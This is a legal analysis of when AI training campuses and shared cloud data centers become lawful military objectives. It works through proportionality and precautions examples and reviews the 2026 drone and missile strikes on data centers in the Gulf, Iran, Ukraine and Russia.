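On the strict reading, probable military adoption of a model is not enough to make the data center training it a military objective. Forecasts of adoption can be unreliable. In January 2026, a foreign analyst might reasonably have expected the next Claude model to serve the Pentagon, but by September most of the classified work had moved to other companies' models. A commander who had bombed an Anthropic training site to keep the next Claude from American forces would have acted on a wrong prediction.

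But the Wildberries example is a problem for the strict reading. Schmitt says that a warehouse that regularly passes components to military buyers qualifies as a military objective by its current use, even though it also serves ordinary shoppers. If a company delivered every new model to an army's classified networks under a standing agreement, its training campus would be rather like that warehouse. It would not matter that almost all of the model's users were civilians. Schmitt says that a power plant supplying a military command post makes an effective contribution even if nearly all its electricity goes to civilians.

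One possible answer is that the warehouse handles parts that will go into drones, while a half-trained general model may still fail its tests, fail to get security approval or lose to a competitor. That answer is weaker when an army routinely receives models from a data center. If it has accepted the last five models from the same campus and has scheduled installation of the sixth, even a strict lawyer might find the evidence of future military use reliable enough. The attacker would still have to show a definite advantage against an army that may already have several models. If the sixth is only slightly better than the fifth, losing it may make no difference on the battlefield.

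On the broad reading, a supply agreement and exceptional hardware could establish purpose earlier, perhaps before the training run begins. Alcala and Nasu do not discuss this case. Their examples concern an army's future use of the equipment itself, but an army that adopts the finished model may never use the campus. To justify attacking the campus, the attacker has to extend their argument from the computers to what the computers produce.

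### Revenue and national power

Even if no army ever uses the campus or its models, the campus may matter to the war because it earns money from customers around the world, pays taxes and gives its country a lead in an important technology. The debate over war-sustaining objects is about whether this kind of economic support can make an object a military objective.

The United States interprets Article 52(2) to cover objects that contribute effectively to the enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability". The usual example is oil for export, which on this view an attacker may destroy because the income pays for the war. The *Manual*, as Schmitt quotes it, argues that an object need not provide immediate tactical gains or contribute to a specific military operation. Congress wrote the phrase "war-sustaining" into the Military Commissions Act of 2009, and President Obama relied on the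 idea when American forces attacked the sources of the Islamic State's income.

In *The Obama Administration and Targeting “War-Sustaining” Objects in Noninternational Armed Conflict*, Goodman (2017) defends the American view. He concedes that most scholars reject it but says they have not dealt with the strongest evidence in its favor. For example, a 1972 ICRC draft of the treaty referred to objects that contribute "effectively and directly" to the enemy's military effort, but the final text omits "directly". A leading 1982 commentary likewise says that the contribution need not be directly connected with combat. Goodman adds that supporters of the narrow reading have overlooked a relevant footnote in that commentary.

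Goodman also cites other states' attacks on economic targets. France, Russia and Britain all attacked the Islamic State's oil facilities, and NATO agreed in 2008 to attack drug laboratories that helped finance the Taliban, although some members questioned whether international law allowed it. He does not accept every precedent that American lawyers have used. Older military handbooks cited claims over cotton from the American Civil War, but he points out that those claims concerned the confiscation and destruction of property, not what an army may target. He would rather lawyers worked out how proportionality applies to economic targets and what would stop the category from growing indefinitely.

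That last problem is the main objection to the American view. Schmitt's July article restates the majority position that state revenue is too remotely connected to military action to be an "effective contribution", and that by the same logic nearly every productive activity in a country at war would qualify. The advantage of an attack is also uncertain, because it depends on markets, national budgets and decisions about military purchases, which may not affect the fighting before the war ends. Schmitt also criticizes the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which wrote in 2005 that few military advantages are more evident than "effective pressure to end an armed conflict". In his view, the hope of forcing an enemy to negotiate is not a *military* advantage.

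Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil have made the debate practical again. After the strikes on the Moscow Refinery, a UN humanitarian official implied in the Security Council that the refinery was a civilian object, according to the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate*. But attacks on oil don't always test the disagreement, because a refinery that fuels the enemy's army is a military objective through its use, as Schmitt notes, whatever income it produces. Some older attacks also had a military rationale. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said in 1966 that bombing North Vietnam's fuel installations would make it harder to send men and supplies south. A precedent supports the American view only if revenue was the actual reason for the attack.

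The American view may also be narrower than its critics believe. Biggerstaff (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, argues that the United States has no separate rule for economic objects. It applies the ordinary two-part test, he argues, and uses "war-sustaining" to describe how an object relates to military operations. If that is right, even an American lawyer would have to show that each campus makes an effective contribution and that attacking it offers a definite advantage.

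The legal case for attacking a commercial training campus is weak even under the American view. The Islamic State paid for its war by selling oil, but a commercial campus belongs to a company, and most of what its customers pay goes to suppliers, employees and investors. Some may reach the treasury as tax, mixed with the taxes of every other business. A wealthy state that lost one campus could borrow to replace the lost tax revenue and buy the same number of missiles. The case is stronger if the government owns the campus, sells computing abroad and depends on that income to pay for the war, because the campus then resembles an export oil field.

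National power is an even weaker ground for attack. A lead in AI may attract allies, speed up science and make a country richer for decades, but Schmitt says that such political and economic ends do not count as military action. Fear that a rival's campus will one day produce a superintelligence does not by itself show that the campus contributes to a present war. If arms manufacturers use the campus to design weapons for the current conflict, the attacker can cite that work instead of the war-sustaining argument. Schmitt also insists that an attacker assess individual objects rather than whole sectors, so a finding that AI is essential to the enemy's economy would not establish that any particular building is a military objective.

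American lawyers also have a practical reason to be careful here. The United States has some of the world's largest AI campuses, and an enemy could cite the American view to justify bombing them.

In the table, "strict" means Klonowska and Schmitt's reading of purpose and the majority view of economic objects. "Broad" means Alcala and Nasu's reading of purpose, extended where necessary to the models a campus produces, and the American view of economic objects. Every "yes" assumes the attacker can also show a definite military advantage.

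| Situation of the campus | Military objective on the strict reading? | Military objective on the broad reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful hardware, no military plans | No | Possibly, if the army has few alternatives |
| Order assigning a hall to the army from a set date | Yes, for that hall, if the evidence is reliable | Yes, for that hall |
| Trained a model that the army now runs elsewhere | No | No, but it may be evidence of future work |
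| Training a model for a military customer | Yes, for the halls doing the work | Yes, for the halls doing the work |
| Retraining a deployed military model | Yes, for the halls doing the work | Yes, for the halls doing the work |
| Training a general model the army will probably adopt | No, unless adoption is nearly certain | Arguable |
| Matters only for revenue or national power | No | Arguable if the revenue pays for the war; no for national power alone |

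## Weighing civilian harm when civilians share the data center

Even when a data center is a military objective, the rules on proportionality and precautions limit an attack on it. These rules matter most at shared cloud sites, where an army may rent one hall while banks, shops and a hospital use the others. Lawyers disagree about whether destroying those other halls counts as civilian harm.

### When one military tenant is enough

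The International Law Association's study group requires a "proximate nexus" between an object and the fighting. Its final report, *The Conduct of Hostilities and International Humanitarian Law* (2017), defines an object physically, as one building or one structure. If soldiers use one of a school's several buildings, only that building can become a military objective, even if people call the whole place a school. The same would be true of a data center campus.

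The rule is much harsher within a single building. Under what the group calls the prevailing understanding, an entire building becomes a lawful target once an army uses any part of it in a way that satisfies Article 52(2). So an army that rents one of a building's ten halls can turn all ten into a military objective. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz also described this to The Intercept as the dominant legal view.

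Some members of the study group thought that if an attacker could identify the military part of a building and strike only that part, the rest should remain civilian. The majority disagreed, and the group as a whole thought that what counts as a military objective should not depend on the attacker's technology. If it did, the same ten halls would be one target for an army with crude rockets, but one target and nine civilian objects for an army with precise missiles. An attacker's better weapons matter instead when it chooses its precautions.

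The boundary between buildings therefore matters a great deal, but it can be unclear. The group asks whether two adjoining houses are one building or two, and whether a minaret is separate from its mosque. It recommends drawing the boundary as narrowly as the circumstances reasonably allow. On this approach, data halls with their own walls and roofs, joined only by a covered walkway, would probably be separate buildings, while halls divided by internal fire walls probably would not. A substation that supplies all the halls is a separate object and can become a military objective by powering the army's hall.

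*AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) takes a stricter view, arguing that an attack on a shared site may be indiscriminate even if an army is using it, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers and military data may be mixed with civilian data. It cites the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, under which, on the paper's reading, a cyber attack on a mostly civilian data center is indiscriminate if a more focused cyber weapon could have disabled the military servers. The argument is persuasive when an attacker bombs a group of separate buildings to reach one of them. It is weaker for a single building because, on the prevailing view, a bomb aimed at the building is aimed at a military objective. The civilian losses then have to be judged mainly under the proportionality rule.

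### Do the civilian halls count?

According to Klonowska and Schmitt, the United States and Israel hold that an indivisible object is a military objective in its entirety. On this view, an attacker could destroy nine halls of bank and school servers without weighing their loss against the military advantage, and would not have to look for a weapon that spared them. It would still have to count harm to the people inside and damage to civilian buildings nearby.

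This view is based on the wording of the rule, which requires the attacker to consider damage to "civilian objects". If the whole building is a military objective, none of it is a civilian object.

The ICRC includes the civilian parts in the comparison. The study group called this the better view but acknowledged the opposite view. In its example, a power station supplies both a military compound and civilians. The station is a military objective, but the attacker must still count the civilians' loss of electricity. Most of the group added that when an army uses only part of a building, the military advantage comes only from destroying that part. On that view, the attacker could not claim any advantage from wrecking the banks' servers at the shared cloud site.

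American practice is less uniform than Klonowska and Schmitt suggest. The study group found support for counting civilian use in the US Navy's handbook for commanders and in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2013 targeting doctrine. It also cites a Pentagon briefing from February 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, which treated attacks on dual-use facilities as automatically causing incidental damage. These documents may reflect policy rather than a belief that the law requires counting civilian use, but they show that American planners have been able to count such losses.

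The ICRC's view better fits a rule meant to protect civilians. On the US and Israeli view, once an army rents one hall in a ten-hall data center, the other nine lose all their weight in the comparison, even though no one could lawfully attack them before and their value to civilians has not changed. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin argue in *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War* (2025) that the "dual-use" label has already made armed forces less hesitant to strike places that civilians depend on. Leaving the civilian halls out of the comparison would remove another reason to hesitate.

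However, the ICRC's view may protect less of a cloud site than it appears to. As Klonowska and Schmitt apply it, the attacker must count the servers it can identify as solely civilian. Cloud software keeps moving work between machines, so few servers may stay solely civilian for long. A hall that the operator reserves for a hospital is easier to identify.

### Which harms count

The direct effects of a bomb include blast, flying fragments, fire and the collapse of the building. The indirect effects may appear later and far away, for example when a hospital cannot open its patient records or a desalination plant loses its control software. Moffet and Travers mention transport, water and electricity among the services that can depend on a data center.

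The study group agreed unanimously that counting only the immediate effects is too narrow. The attacker must also count reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, and the group found no basis for a fixed time limit. Under the trial judgment in *Galić*, the test is what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected.

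Klonowska and Schmitt say that an attacker must weigh indirect deaths, injuries and physical damage on either view of the civilian halls. On the US and Israeli view, the attacker can therefore ignore damage to the hospital's servers inside the target but must count the likely death of a patient because those servers have stopped.

They also warn that such effects are hard to predict, because outsiders seldom know which services a data center hosts. But a health ministry may have announced its cloud contract, and an intelligence service that has studied a building closely enough to find the army's hall will often have learned something about the other tenants. If an attacker could have predicted a death from information it already had, the death was foreseeable even if the attacker chose not to look at that information.

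**Loss of function.** Suppose the pumps at a waterworks stop because their control software ran in the destroyed building. The pumps are intact, and nobody falls ill because the city has three days of water in its tanks. The study group would count this as damage because it takes the word to include loss of functionality. Klonowska and Schmitt describe whether it does as unsettled. The answer matters a great deal for data centers, because many of the objects an attack affects are elsewhere and suffer no physical damage.

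An attack on the power supply makes the disagreement plainer. If the attacker destroys a substation that serves all ten halls, every server may survive while every tenant loses service. On a strictly physical reading, the attacker would count only deaths, injuries and physical damage, including any that follow from the outage. On the study group's reading, it would also have to count civilian equipment that no longer works. (Whether lost data counts as damage depends on a separate dispute about whether data is an object.)

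Mere inconvenience does not count as civilian harm. Klonowska and Schmitt treat the trouble that people in Dubai had reaching their banking data as inconvenience, unless it eventually led to something like severe hunger. The study group reaches nearly the same result, saying that inconvenience will usually not be excessive, but it set no threshold at which an interruption becomes a loss of function. A shop's payment terminal failing for an afternoon is an inconvenience, but a failure that lasts a month is much closer to a loss of function.

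### The people on shift

Technicians, guards and cleaners are civilians even when they work in a hall that only the army uses. The study group agreed that civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. During that time an attacker may target them, and their deaths do not count as civilian harm. Working inside a military objective is dangerous, but it is not direct participation.

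On March 31, 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guard declared 18 American technology companies "legitimate targets" and told their employees to evacuate. Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026), by Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon, examines what this could mean for the staff of Palantir, the company behind Maven. It uses three conditions from guidance that the ICRC published in 2009. The guidance is not binding, but lawyers widely start from it, and a person's act has to meet all three conditions:

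1. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects.
2. It must cause that harm directly, in one causal step, or be an integral part of a concrete and coordinated tactical operation that does.
3. It must be specifically designed to cause the harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another.

A technician who replaces a failed cooling pump in the army's hall does not meet the second condition, because the guidance excludes work that only maintains an army's capacity to fight, however useful that work is. If the technician does not know that the army uses the hall, the third condition is not met either. An engineer who uses the model to select targets for that night's strikes and sends them to the attacking forces probably meets all three.

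Most of the argument concerns the people between these two cases. As Keskin Kalyon explains, Schmitt would ask how critical an act is to the direct use of violence against the enemy, and has argued that Iranian nuclear scientists might qualify as direct participants in hostilities on that basis. Under the ICRC guidance, being indispensable is not enough. The difference could be severe for AI companies, because Schmitt's test might expose a leading researcher to attack for training a military model on a campus far from the front. The guidance normally treats scientific research and weapons production as too remote to qualify, so the researcher would remain protected and would count as a civilian in any attack on the campus.

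Keskin Kalyon rejects the idea that every specialist with critical skills is a target, but she would not limit direct participation to work on one identified strike. She argues that an engineer who operates Maven as part of the campaign against Iran could qualify without knowing when or where the strikes will take place. This stretches the guidance considerably, because a campaign can last for months and include thousands of strikes, which is hard to describe as a "concrete and coordinated tactical operation". Her reading is more convincing for an engineer assigned to one planned series of attacks. Even then, the engineer can be targeted only during the participation, and a cleaner working nearby does not become a target.

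The United States takes a wider view of who belongs to a non-state armed group. According to Hathaway and colleagues, the Pentagon's *Manual* treats even those who cook or drive for such a group as "constructively part" of it. A technician might therefore face greater danger from American forces when the military tenant is an armed group than when it is a state's army.

### An example with numbers

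Suppose a cloud site occupies one building with ten equal halls. The enemy army uses Hall 7 to run a model that selects artillery targets. The other nine halls serve civilian customers, including a network of eight hospitals that keeps its patient records and drug orders in Hall 2. If the site fails, the hospitals' backup system needs 36 hours to take over.

The attacker plans to destroy the building at 3 a.m., when 14 people are on shift, and expects ten of them to die. It also expects four hospital patients to die because doctors cannot see their records in time, and the blast to damage a warehouse next door. The enemy would lose its targeting model for five days.

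| Expected result | US and Israeli view | ICRC view |
|---|---|---|
| Ten staff killed | Counts | Counts |
| Four patients killed | Counts | Counts |
| Warehouse damaged | Counts | Counts |
| Nine civilian halls destroyed | Does not count | Counts, as far as the attacker can identify them as civilian |
| Undamaged hospital equipment stops working | Disputed | Disputed |
| Shoppers cannot place orders for two days | Does not count | Does not count |

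Both views thus give 14 civilian deaths. If two of the ten staff were engineers directly participating in hostilities at the time, the number would fall to 12. The views differ over the nine halls.

No formula converts civilian deaths into a number of days that the enemy must fight without a targeting model. The study group says a nearly mathematical comparison is sometimes possible, as when an attack on 100 enemy fighters is likely to kill three civilians, but otherwise it relies on the judgment of a reasonable military commander. This standard is objective, so a commander's sincere belief that the harm is acceptable is not enough to make the attack proportionate.

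Suppose 5,000 of the attacker's soldiers will cross a river at dawn, and the model in Hall 7 directs the defender's artillery covering the crossing. The attacker may count the soldiers it expects to save as a military advantage if the benefit is concrete and direct. Many commanders would probably find 14 civilian deaths tragic but not excessive here, and adding nine destroyed halls to the harm might not change their minds. If instead the front is quiet and the defender can move the model to another site within an hour, 14 deaths would almost certainly be excessive, however the attacker views the halls.

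The choice of view becomes decisive when few lives are at risk. Suppose the hospitals' backup starts within seconds and the building has no staff at night. The army can still move its model within an hour, so the advantage is slight, though perhaps enough to meet the definition of a military objective. On the US and Israeli view, the attacker weighs only a damaged warehouse against that advantage, and the strike may well be lawful. On the ICRC's view, the attacker must also count nine civilian halls. If each holds 5,000 servers, the harm includes 45,000 civilian servers, which looks excessive for an hour's interruption.

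### The same comparison for a training campus

The proportionality rule matters for the training campus only once military work has made it a military objective, so this example assumes that a training run for the defense ministry occupies all 18 buildings. The night shift has 40 people, and the attacker expects the strike to kill 12 of them. The nearest houses are three kilometers away, and no hospital or waterworks depends on the site.

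Only those 12 expected deaths count as civilian harm in the comparison. The US and Israeli view and the ICRC view lead to the same answer, because every hall is doing military work. If a warning gave the staff time to leave, the expected number of deaths might fall to zero. The attack might also delay a better commercial model by a year for people around the world, but the proportionality rule does not count that kind of delay. An attacker with a definite military advantage would have very little civilian harm to weigh against it.

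The result changes if the military run occupies only one building, because damage to the other 17 then counts on both views. The Intercept puts the cost of Amazon's campus in Indiana at $11 billion. If the cost were split evenly among 18 buildings, a bomb that also wrecked a neighboring building would destroy about $600 million of civilian property. The law does not set a dollar amount at which such damage becomes excessive.

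An attack on a campus that also runs models for hospitals would involve more civilian harm to weigh, as with the shared cloud site. Without such customers, proportionality protects a remote campus much less than its cost and importance might suggest, so its protection depends mainly on whether it is a military objective.

### Precautions in attack

An attack that passes the proportionality test can still be unlawful if the attacker could feasibly have caused less harm. The study group supports defining feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, "including humanitarian and military considerations".

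Verifying a target includes checking for civilians in the building as well as confirming the enemy's use of it. In 2017 the American-led coalition bombed a building near Raqqa, Syria, and said that only the Islamic State had used it. As Hathaway and colleagues recount, local residents reported some Islamic State presence, but the building was a former school that housed displaced families. Human Rights Watch documented at least 40 civilian deaths, and the coalition later admitted to 40. An attacker that has found the hall an army uses in a data center can make a similar mistake by assuming that nobody is in the rest of the building.

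The attacker must then consider a narrower strike. In the ten-hall example, suppose a small missile aimed at Hall 7 would probably kill three people instead of ten, leave the hospitals' system running, and still disable the targeting model for five days. If the attacker can feasibly use such a missile, it must use it or call off the attack. This is true even under the US and Israeli view, because the smaller strike would save lives. If the building were empty and the hospitals had a working backup, the US and Israeli view would not require the attacker to spare the other nine halls for their own sake, but the ICRC's view would.

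Damage from a strike on one hall may spread to others. Klonowska and Schmitt doubt that a physical attack would often damage one server without affecting others in the building, partly because of the risk of fire. Amazon reported that firefighting caused further water damage at its sites in the Gulf. A realistic estimate of the harm from the small missile has to include smoke, water, and the loss of any power or cooling equipment that the halls share.

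A cyber operation might avoid this civilian harm by cutting the army off from its data or disabling only the servers in Hall 7. Klonowska and Schmitt say that, in the ICRC's view, an attacker must consider this option if it is feasible. The operation need not keep the hall offline for as long as a bomb would. If the river crossing takes 12 hours, a one-day shutdown is about as useful as a five-day one. But the attacker may reasonably doubt that the operation will work at the right moment, or fear that malicious code will spread to the hospitals' servers.

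The attacker may also have a secret way into the network that it can use only once. The study group accepts that a commander may save a scarce weapon for a later occasion when it would be more appropriate, and the same reasoning could apply to this kind of access. The American *Manual* also lists money among the factors that affect feasibility, but the study group found that position controversial and saw no basis in law for it. An attacker does not have to buy the most precise weapon available, but once it has a suitable one, it cannot use a more harmful weapon just to save money.

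The study group would excuse an attacker from warning civilians only when a warning would create a genuine risk that the mission fails, not when it would slightly reduce tactical advantage. In a data center, that risk depends largely on what the attacker wants to destroy. An army using the data center may be able to move its software elsewhere within an hour, so a warning could defeat an attack meant to interrupt the model right away, but the army cannot move a hall full of chips that quickly. If the chips are scarce and the attack is meant to destroy them, 30 minutes' notice by telephone could save the workers inside with little loss of military advantage, unless it also gave air defenses time to prepare.

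A call warning the data center would not help the hospital patients. If the attacker can safely warn the hospitals too, the hospitals could print drug orders and start their backup system before the building is hit. Staff who ignore a warning or cannot leave remain civilians, so the attacker must still count their expected deaths.

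## The data centers struck in 2026 and the legal reasons given

Between March and December 2026, drones or missiles hit data centers in the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Iran, Ukraine and Russia. The attackers usually claimed that enemy armed forces used the sites. They also gave reasons that, even if true, would not make a data center a military objective.

### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

On March 1, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the Emirates with Shahed 136 drones. Just Security reports that the strikes caused a devastating fire and power outages, and that the sites had not fully recovered ten days later. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. A third Amazon data center, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, reportedly because a drone hit something nearby. It is unclear whether the drone was aimed at the data center. If it was, Iran first had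 to establish that the building was a military objective. If Iran was instead aiming at a lawful target nearby, the damage to the data center raises a question of proportionality.

SMEX, a digital rights organization in Beirut, reports that attacks in March and April caused further damage to Amazon's facilities in Bahrain. One of these attacks came on April 1, according to a *Financial Times* report that Georgia Tech cites. Iranian state media then claimed that Iran had attacked an Oracle data center in Dubai on April 2, but the attacker's own claim does not establish that anything hit the site.

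The 18 American companies that Iran's Revolutionary Guard declared targets on March 31 included Palantir, Microsoft and Oracle, but also HP and Intel. Iran also threatened OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abu Dhabi, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*. Of the Gulf sites that Iran attacked or threatened, Stargate is probably the most like the training campus. A published list has no effect on a building's legal status, so an HP sales office and a server hall that runs targeting software would need separate assessments even if both companies were on the list.

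Mint's *Decoded* reports that in September Amazon said it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" held only at two of the damaged facilities. Most customers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data that was still accessible. An army with copies at several sites would have lost little, while a small business without a backup may have lost its records permanently. Whether lost records count as civilian harm depends on whether data is an object under the law of armed conflict, which is disputed. If they do count, a future attacker will find it hard to argue, after Amazon's statement, that it could not have foreseen such a loss.

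### The strikes in Tehran

On March 11, a missile hit a Tehran data center belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. American or Israeli forces apparently fired it, according to a *Jerusalem Post* report that Georgia Tech cites. SMEX cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centers in the city, including one reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guard.

The Guard is part of Iran's armed forces, so a data center that runs its systems would be legally similar to the base hall. A bank's data center is normally civilian. An attacker might argue that the bank moves money for the government or pays soldiers. The first claim relies on the war-sustaining argument, which most lawyers outside the United States reject. Paying soldiers is more closely connected to the fighting, but a missile crew can keep firing after a late salary payment, so the attacker would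 still have to explain what military advantage it expected.

### Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centers

Russia has attacked data centers and other digital infrastructure in Ukraine since mid-September, according to media reports cited in Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). One drone hit a data center in a Kyiv business district and killed four people in the area, according to BBC reporting cited by Tom's Hardware. The attacks left about 100,000 households without internet.

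Russia's long campaign against Ukrainian data centers included attacks on five in October alone, according to *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026), a tally of Russian Defense Ministry reports by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The ministry usually gives a short reason for each attack. The examples below come from *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), a report by the Russian technology news site CNews, except those for Be-Mobile and Parkovyi, which come from Sputnik's *Russia Strikes Data Centers to Cripple Digital Backbone of Ukraine’s Military Command* (2026).

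| Site | Date in 2026 | Military use claimed by Russia |
|---|---|---|
| De Novo, Kyiv | September | Processing intelligence |
| New-Telco | September | Exchanging the Ukrainian Defense Ministry's internet traffic |
| United DC | September | International communications for Ukraine's intelligence services |
| Be-Mobile and Parkovyi, Kyiv | Late September | Processing and transmitting data for the army |
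| Vodafone and Omega Telecom, Kyiv | Late September | High-speed internet for the armed forces |
| Ukrsibbank, Kyiv | Early October | Collecting, processing and storing intelligence |
| A data center in Dnipro | Night before December 2 | Communications and internet for processing intelligence and satellite images |

If true, all of these claims could support a finding of effective contribution to military action, but some are stronger than others. Processing satellite images for an army is military work. An internet provider may only have soldiers among its many customers, as most large providers in a country at war probably do. The military advantage of striking a provider also depends on whether the army can use another network. Tom's Hardware reports that a Ukrainian official described the country's internet as highly decentralized. If so, the loss of one provider would be less serious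 for the army as well as for civilians.

Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, rejected Russia's reasons, saying that warnings of missile and drone attacks depend on this infrastructure and that "it is not a military target". Deaths caused by undelivered warnings count in the proportionality assessment if Russia could have foreseen them. But a data center can carry air-raid warnings and also process military intelligence, so its civilian importance does not disprove Russia's claim.

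The Russian ministry's own language also weakens its case. Таралеж's *Центровете за данни*, a Bulgarian report, says the ministry mockingly called the series of attacks a "digital detox". The phrase suggests that the ministry at least welcomed cutting civilians off from the internet. The army may still have used the sites, but civilians' loss of internet access is not a military advantage.

### Ukraine's attacks on Yandex and Sberbank

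In October, Ukrainian drones struck three Yandex data centers in about a week, in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. Yandex is Russia's largest internet company. HeadTopics' *우크라이나 데이터센터 폭격, 환경오염 위험성 경고*, a Korean report on the environmental effects of such attacks, dates the Sasovo strike to October 8 and says satellite images from October 20 show heavy destruction.

According to Xinhua, the Ukrainian drone maker Fire Point said its drones had disabled several modules of the Kaluga site, which it called Yandex's largest. The site's design capacity is 63 megawatts, about a twentieth of what the computing hardware at Colossus 2 draws. Mint reports that the affected Yandex sites housed three supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips. These machines were important for Russia but well behind the frontier, since the A100 dates from 2020.

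In mid-October, Ukraine struck a data center in the Saratov region owned by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. A senior bank official said the attack had not affected its operations, according to Fakti.bg's *Data Center Strikes*, which relays a *Politico* article. Mint says the site was still under construction, which would explain the lack of disruption. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* reports that other October attacks affected sites linked to the internet company VK and the Federal Tax Service.

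The outages affected taxi apps, digital wallets, airport websites and glucose monitors, according to *Data centre warfare* (2026) by the Digital Economic Security Lab (DIESL), a research group led by Vili Lehdonvirta of Aalto University and Oxford. Losing a taxi app is an inconvenience, but a diabetic who cannot see a glucose reading might be injured, and an attacker would have to count that injury if it was foreseeable.

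Ukraine said its strikes were meant to disrupt military planning and communications, according to the *Politico* article. It also described them as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers, and President Zelensky said they had made social networks less toxic.

### Striking a site to learn what it does

Iranian state television said that the attacks on Amazon's data centers were meant "to identify the role" that the sites played in the enemy's military and intelligence work. This is the weakest legal reason given in 2026, because an attacker must establish that an object is a military objective before attacking it. Klonowska and Schmitt add that it is unclear how Iran hoped to learn anything from drone strikes.

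Soldiers sometimes fire into a row of trees to see whether anyone fires back, which can be lawful if the trees are empty or hide only enemy troops. A commercial data center is normally a civilian object, so an attacker that damages one as a test has already done the harm that the rule against attacking civilian objects is meant to prevent.

State television may have worded the reason badly. Klonowska and Schmitt think Iran more likely attacked because the United States or another enemy *might* have been using the sites. The sites' status would then have been in doubt, and the presumption of civilian status would apply unless Iran had better information.

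Some public evidence suggests that the American military did not use the data centers. The sites were not on American bases, and Klonowska and Schmitt know of no special authorization to store Defense Department data there. They consider support for military AI a more likely use than data storage. If American forces did rely on the sites for operations in the region, the two lawyers would accept that an attack offered a definite military advantage.

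The two lawyers therefore conclude that Iran violated the ban on attacking civilian objects if no armed force was using the buildings or was almost certain to use them. If the buildings were military objectives, the attacks could still have been disproportionate or careless, and the lawyers say too little information is public to settle this.

### Military intelligence and military AI

The best legal reason for attacking a data center is that it supports the enemy's forces. Kubo Mačák, an expert in international humanitarian law, told *Politico* that there may be grounds to treat one as a military objective if it stores military intelligence or powers AI tools for military purposes. Ukraine would still need evidence that the Yandex sites did either.

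Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research institute, told *Politico* that the attacks on data centers probably violate international humanitarian law and could set a dangerous precedent as people depend more on digital services. That dependence is a good reason to worry about civilian harm, but it is not evidence about whether a particular Yandex building was being used for military work.

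*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, October 29, 2026) examines four legal questions that the Russian and Ukrainian attacks raise. According to *ВСУ нарушают международное право ударами по дата-центрам России* (Koleda, 2026), a summary on a pro-Russian news site, the two professors think Ukraine's strikes may violate the law because Ukraine has not confirmed that the sites had a military use. Koleda's headline states without qualification that Ukrainian forces are violating international law.

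The weaker wording is easier to defend because the law of armed conflict requires an attacker to have enough evidence before it attacks, but not to publish that evidence. Outsiders can reasonably doubt an unsupported claim, but the lack of published evidence does not prove that a site was civilian. The same applies to Russia, whose ministry typically offers a sentence about each site Russian forces attack.

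Public measurements also provide little evidence of whether an army uses a particular data center. DIESL found that only about 5 percent of Russian public-sector domains appear to depend directly on Yandex. But a military system on a closed network may have no public domain, so an army could use a Yandex data center without affecting that figure.

Some public arguments concern a company or its customers. Alexei Leonkov, a Russian military analyst, said that the Ukrainian data centers officially provided telecommunications but were also part of the army's command system. In Sputnik's *Russia’s Methodical Data Center Strikes Wiping Out Ukraine’s Dual-Use Digital Infrastructure* (2026), he called the presence of Palantir and another company linked to the Pentagon at these sites "no coincidence". Palantir's presence alone would not support Russia's case, because the company also has civilian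 customers, but evidence that it was using a particular hall to process drone targets would.

Ukraine's choice of targets raises a similar problem. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* discusses an operation against payment systems and contact centers, which Ukraine announced as part of the same campaign as its attacks on the Wildberries warehouses. These targets had no connection to drone components, and the article treats their selection as evidence that the campaign was against the whole company. DIESL counts six large Yandex data centers, and Ukraine hit three of them in about a week. All three may have done military work, but Ukraine needs a separate reason for attacking each one. If its only reason was that they belonged to Yandex, the attacks were unlawful.

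President Vladimir Putin has ordered private data centers to reserve 10 percent of their capacity for Russian information services. According to TechRadar, the owners can keep using that capacity until a government subcommission demands it, and then they have 24 hours to hand it over.

On the strict reading of "purpose", the order does not show an intended military use of every private data center in Russia, though Ukraine might argue that it does. The order covers information services in general, and the government has not yet decided which services will use which building.

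The order could also reduce the military advantage of an attack. Russian companies already use nearly 90 percent of the country's cloud capacity, according to industry sources cited by TechRadar. If Ukraine destroyed a shared site, the Russian government could move military work to reserved capacity elsewhere within a day, displacing civilian customers there. A Ukrainian commander who foresees this would have to expect less disruption to the army and more to civilians.

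If the Sberbank site was still under construction and no part of it was operating, Ukraine could not rely on its present use and would need reliable evidence that the armed forces were going to use it. A bank's plan to train AI models there would not be enough on the strict reading. On the broad reading, powerful hardware might count for more, especially in a country that has trouble importing advanced chips.

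### Bots, propaganda and the AI race

After the attacks on Yandex, users of X said they saw fewer posts from pro-Russian bots. CAT-UA, a group of Ukrainian analysts, also recorded a decline in bot networks that oppose mobilization and call for Zelensky's resignation, according to LB.ua's *Удари по російських дата-центрах* (2026). But independent researchers found no evidence that the strikes directly disrupted Russian disinformation campaigns, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*.

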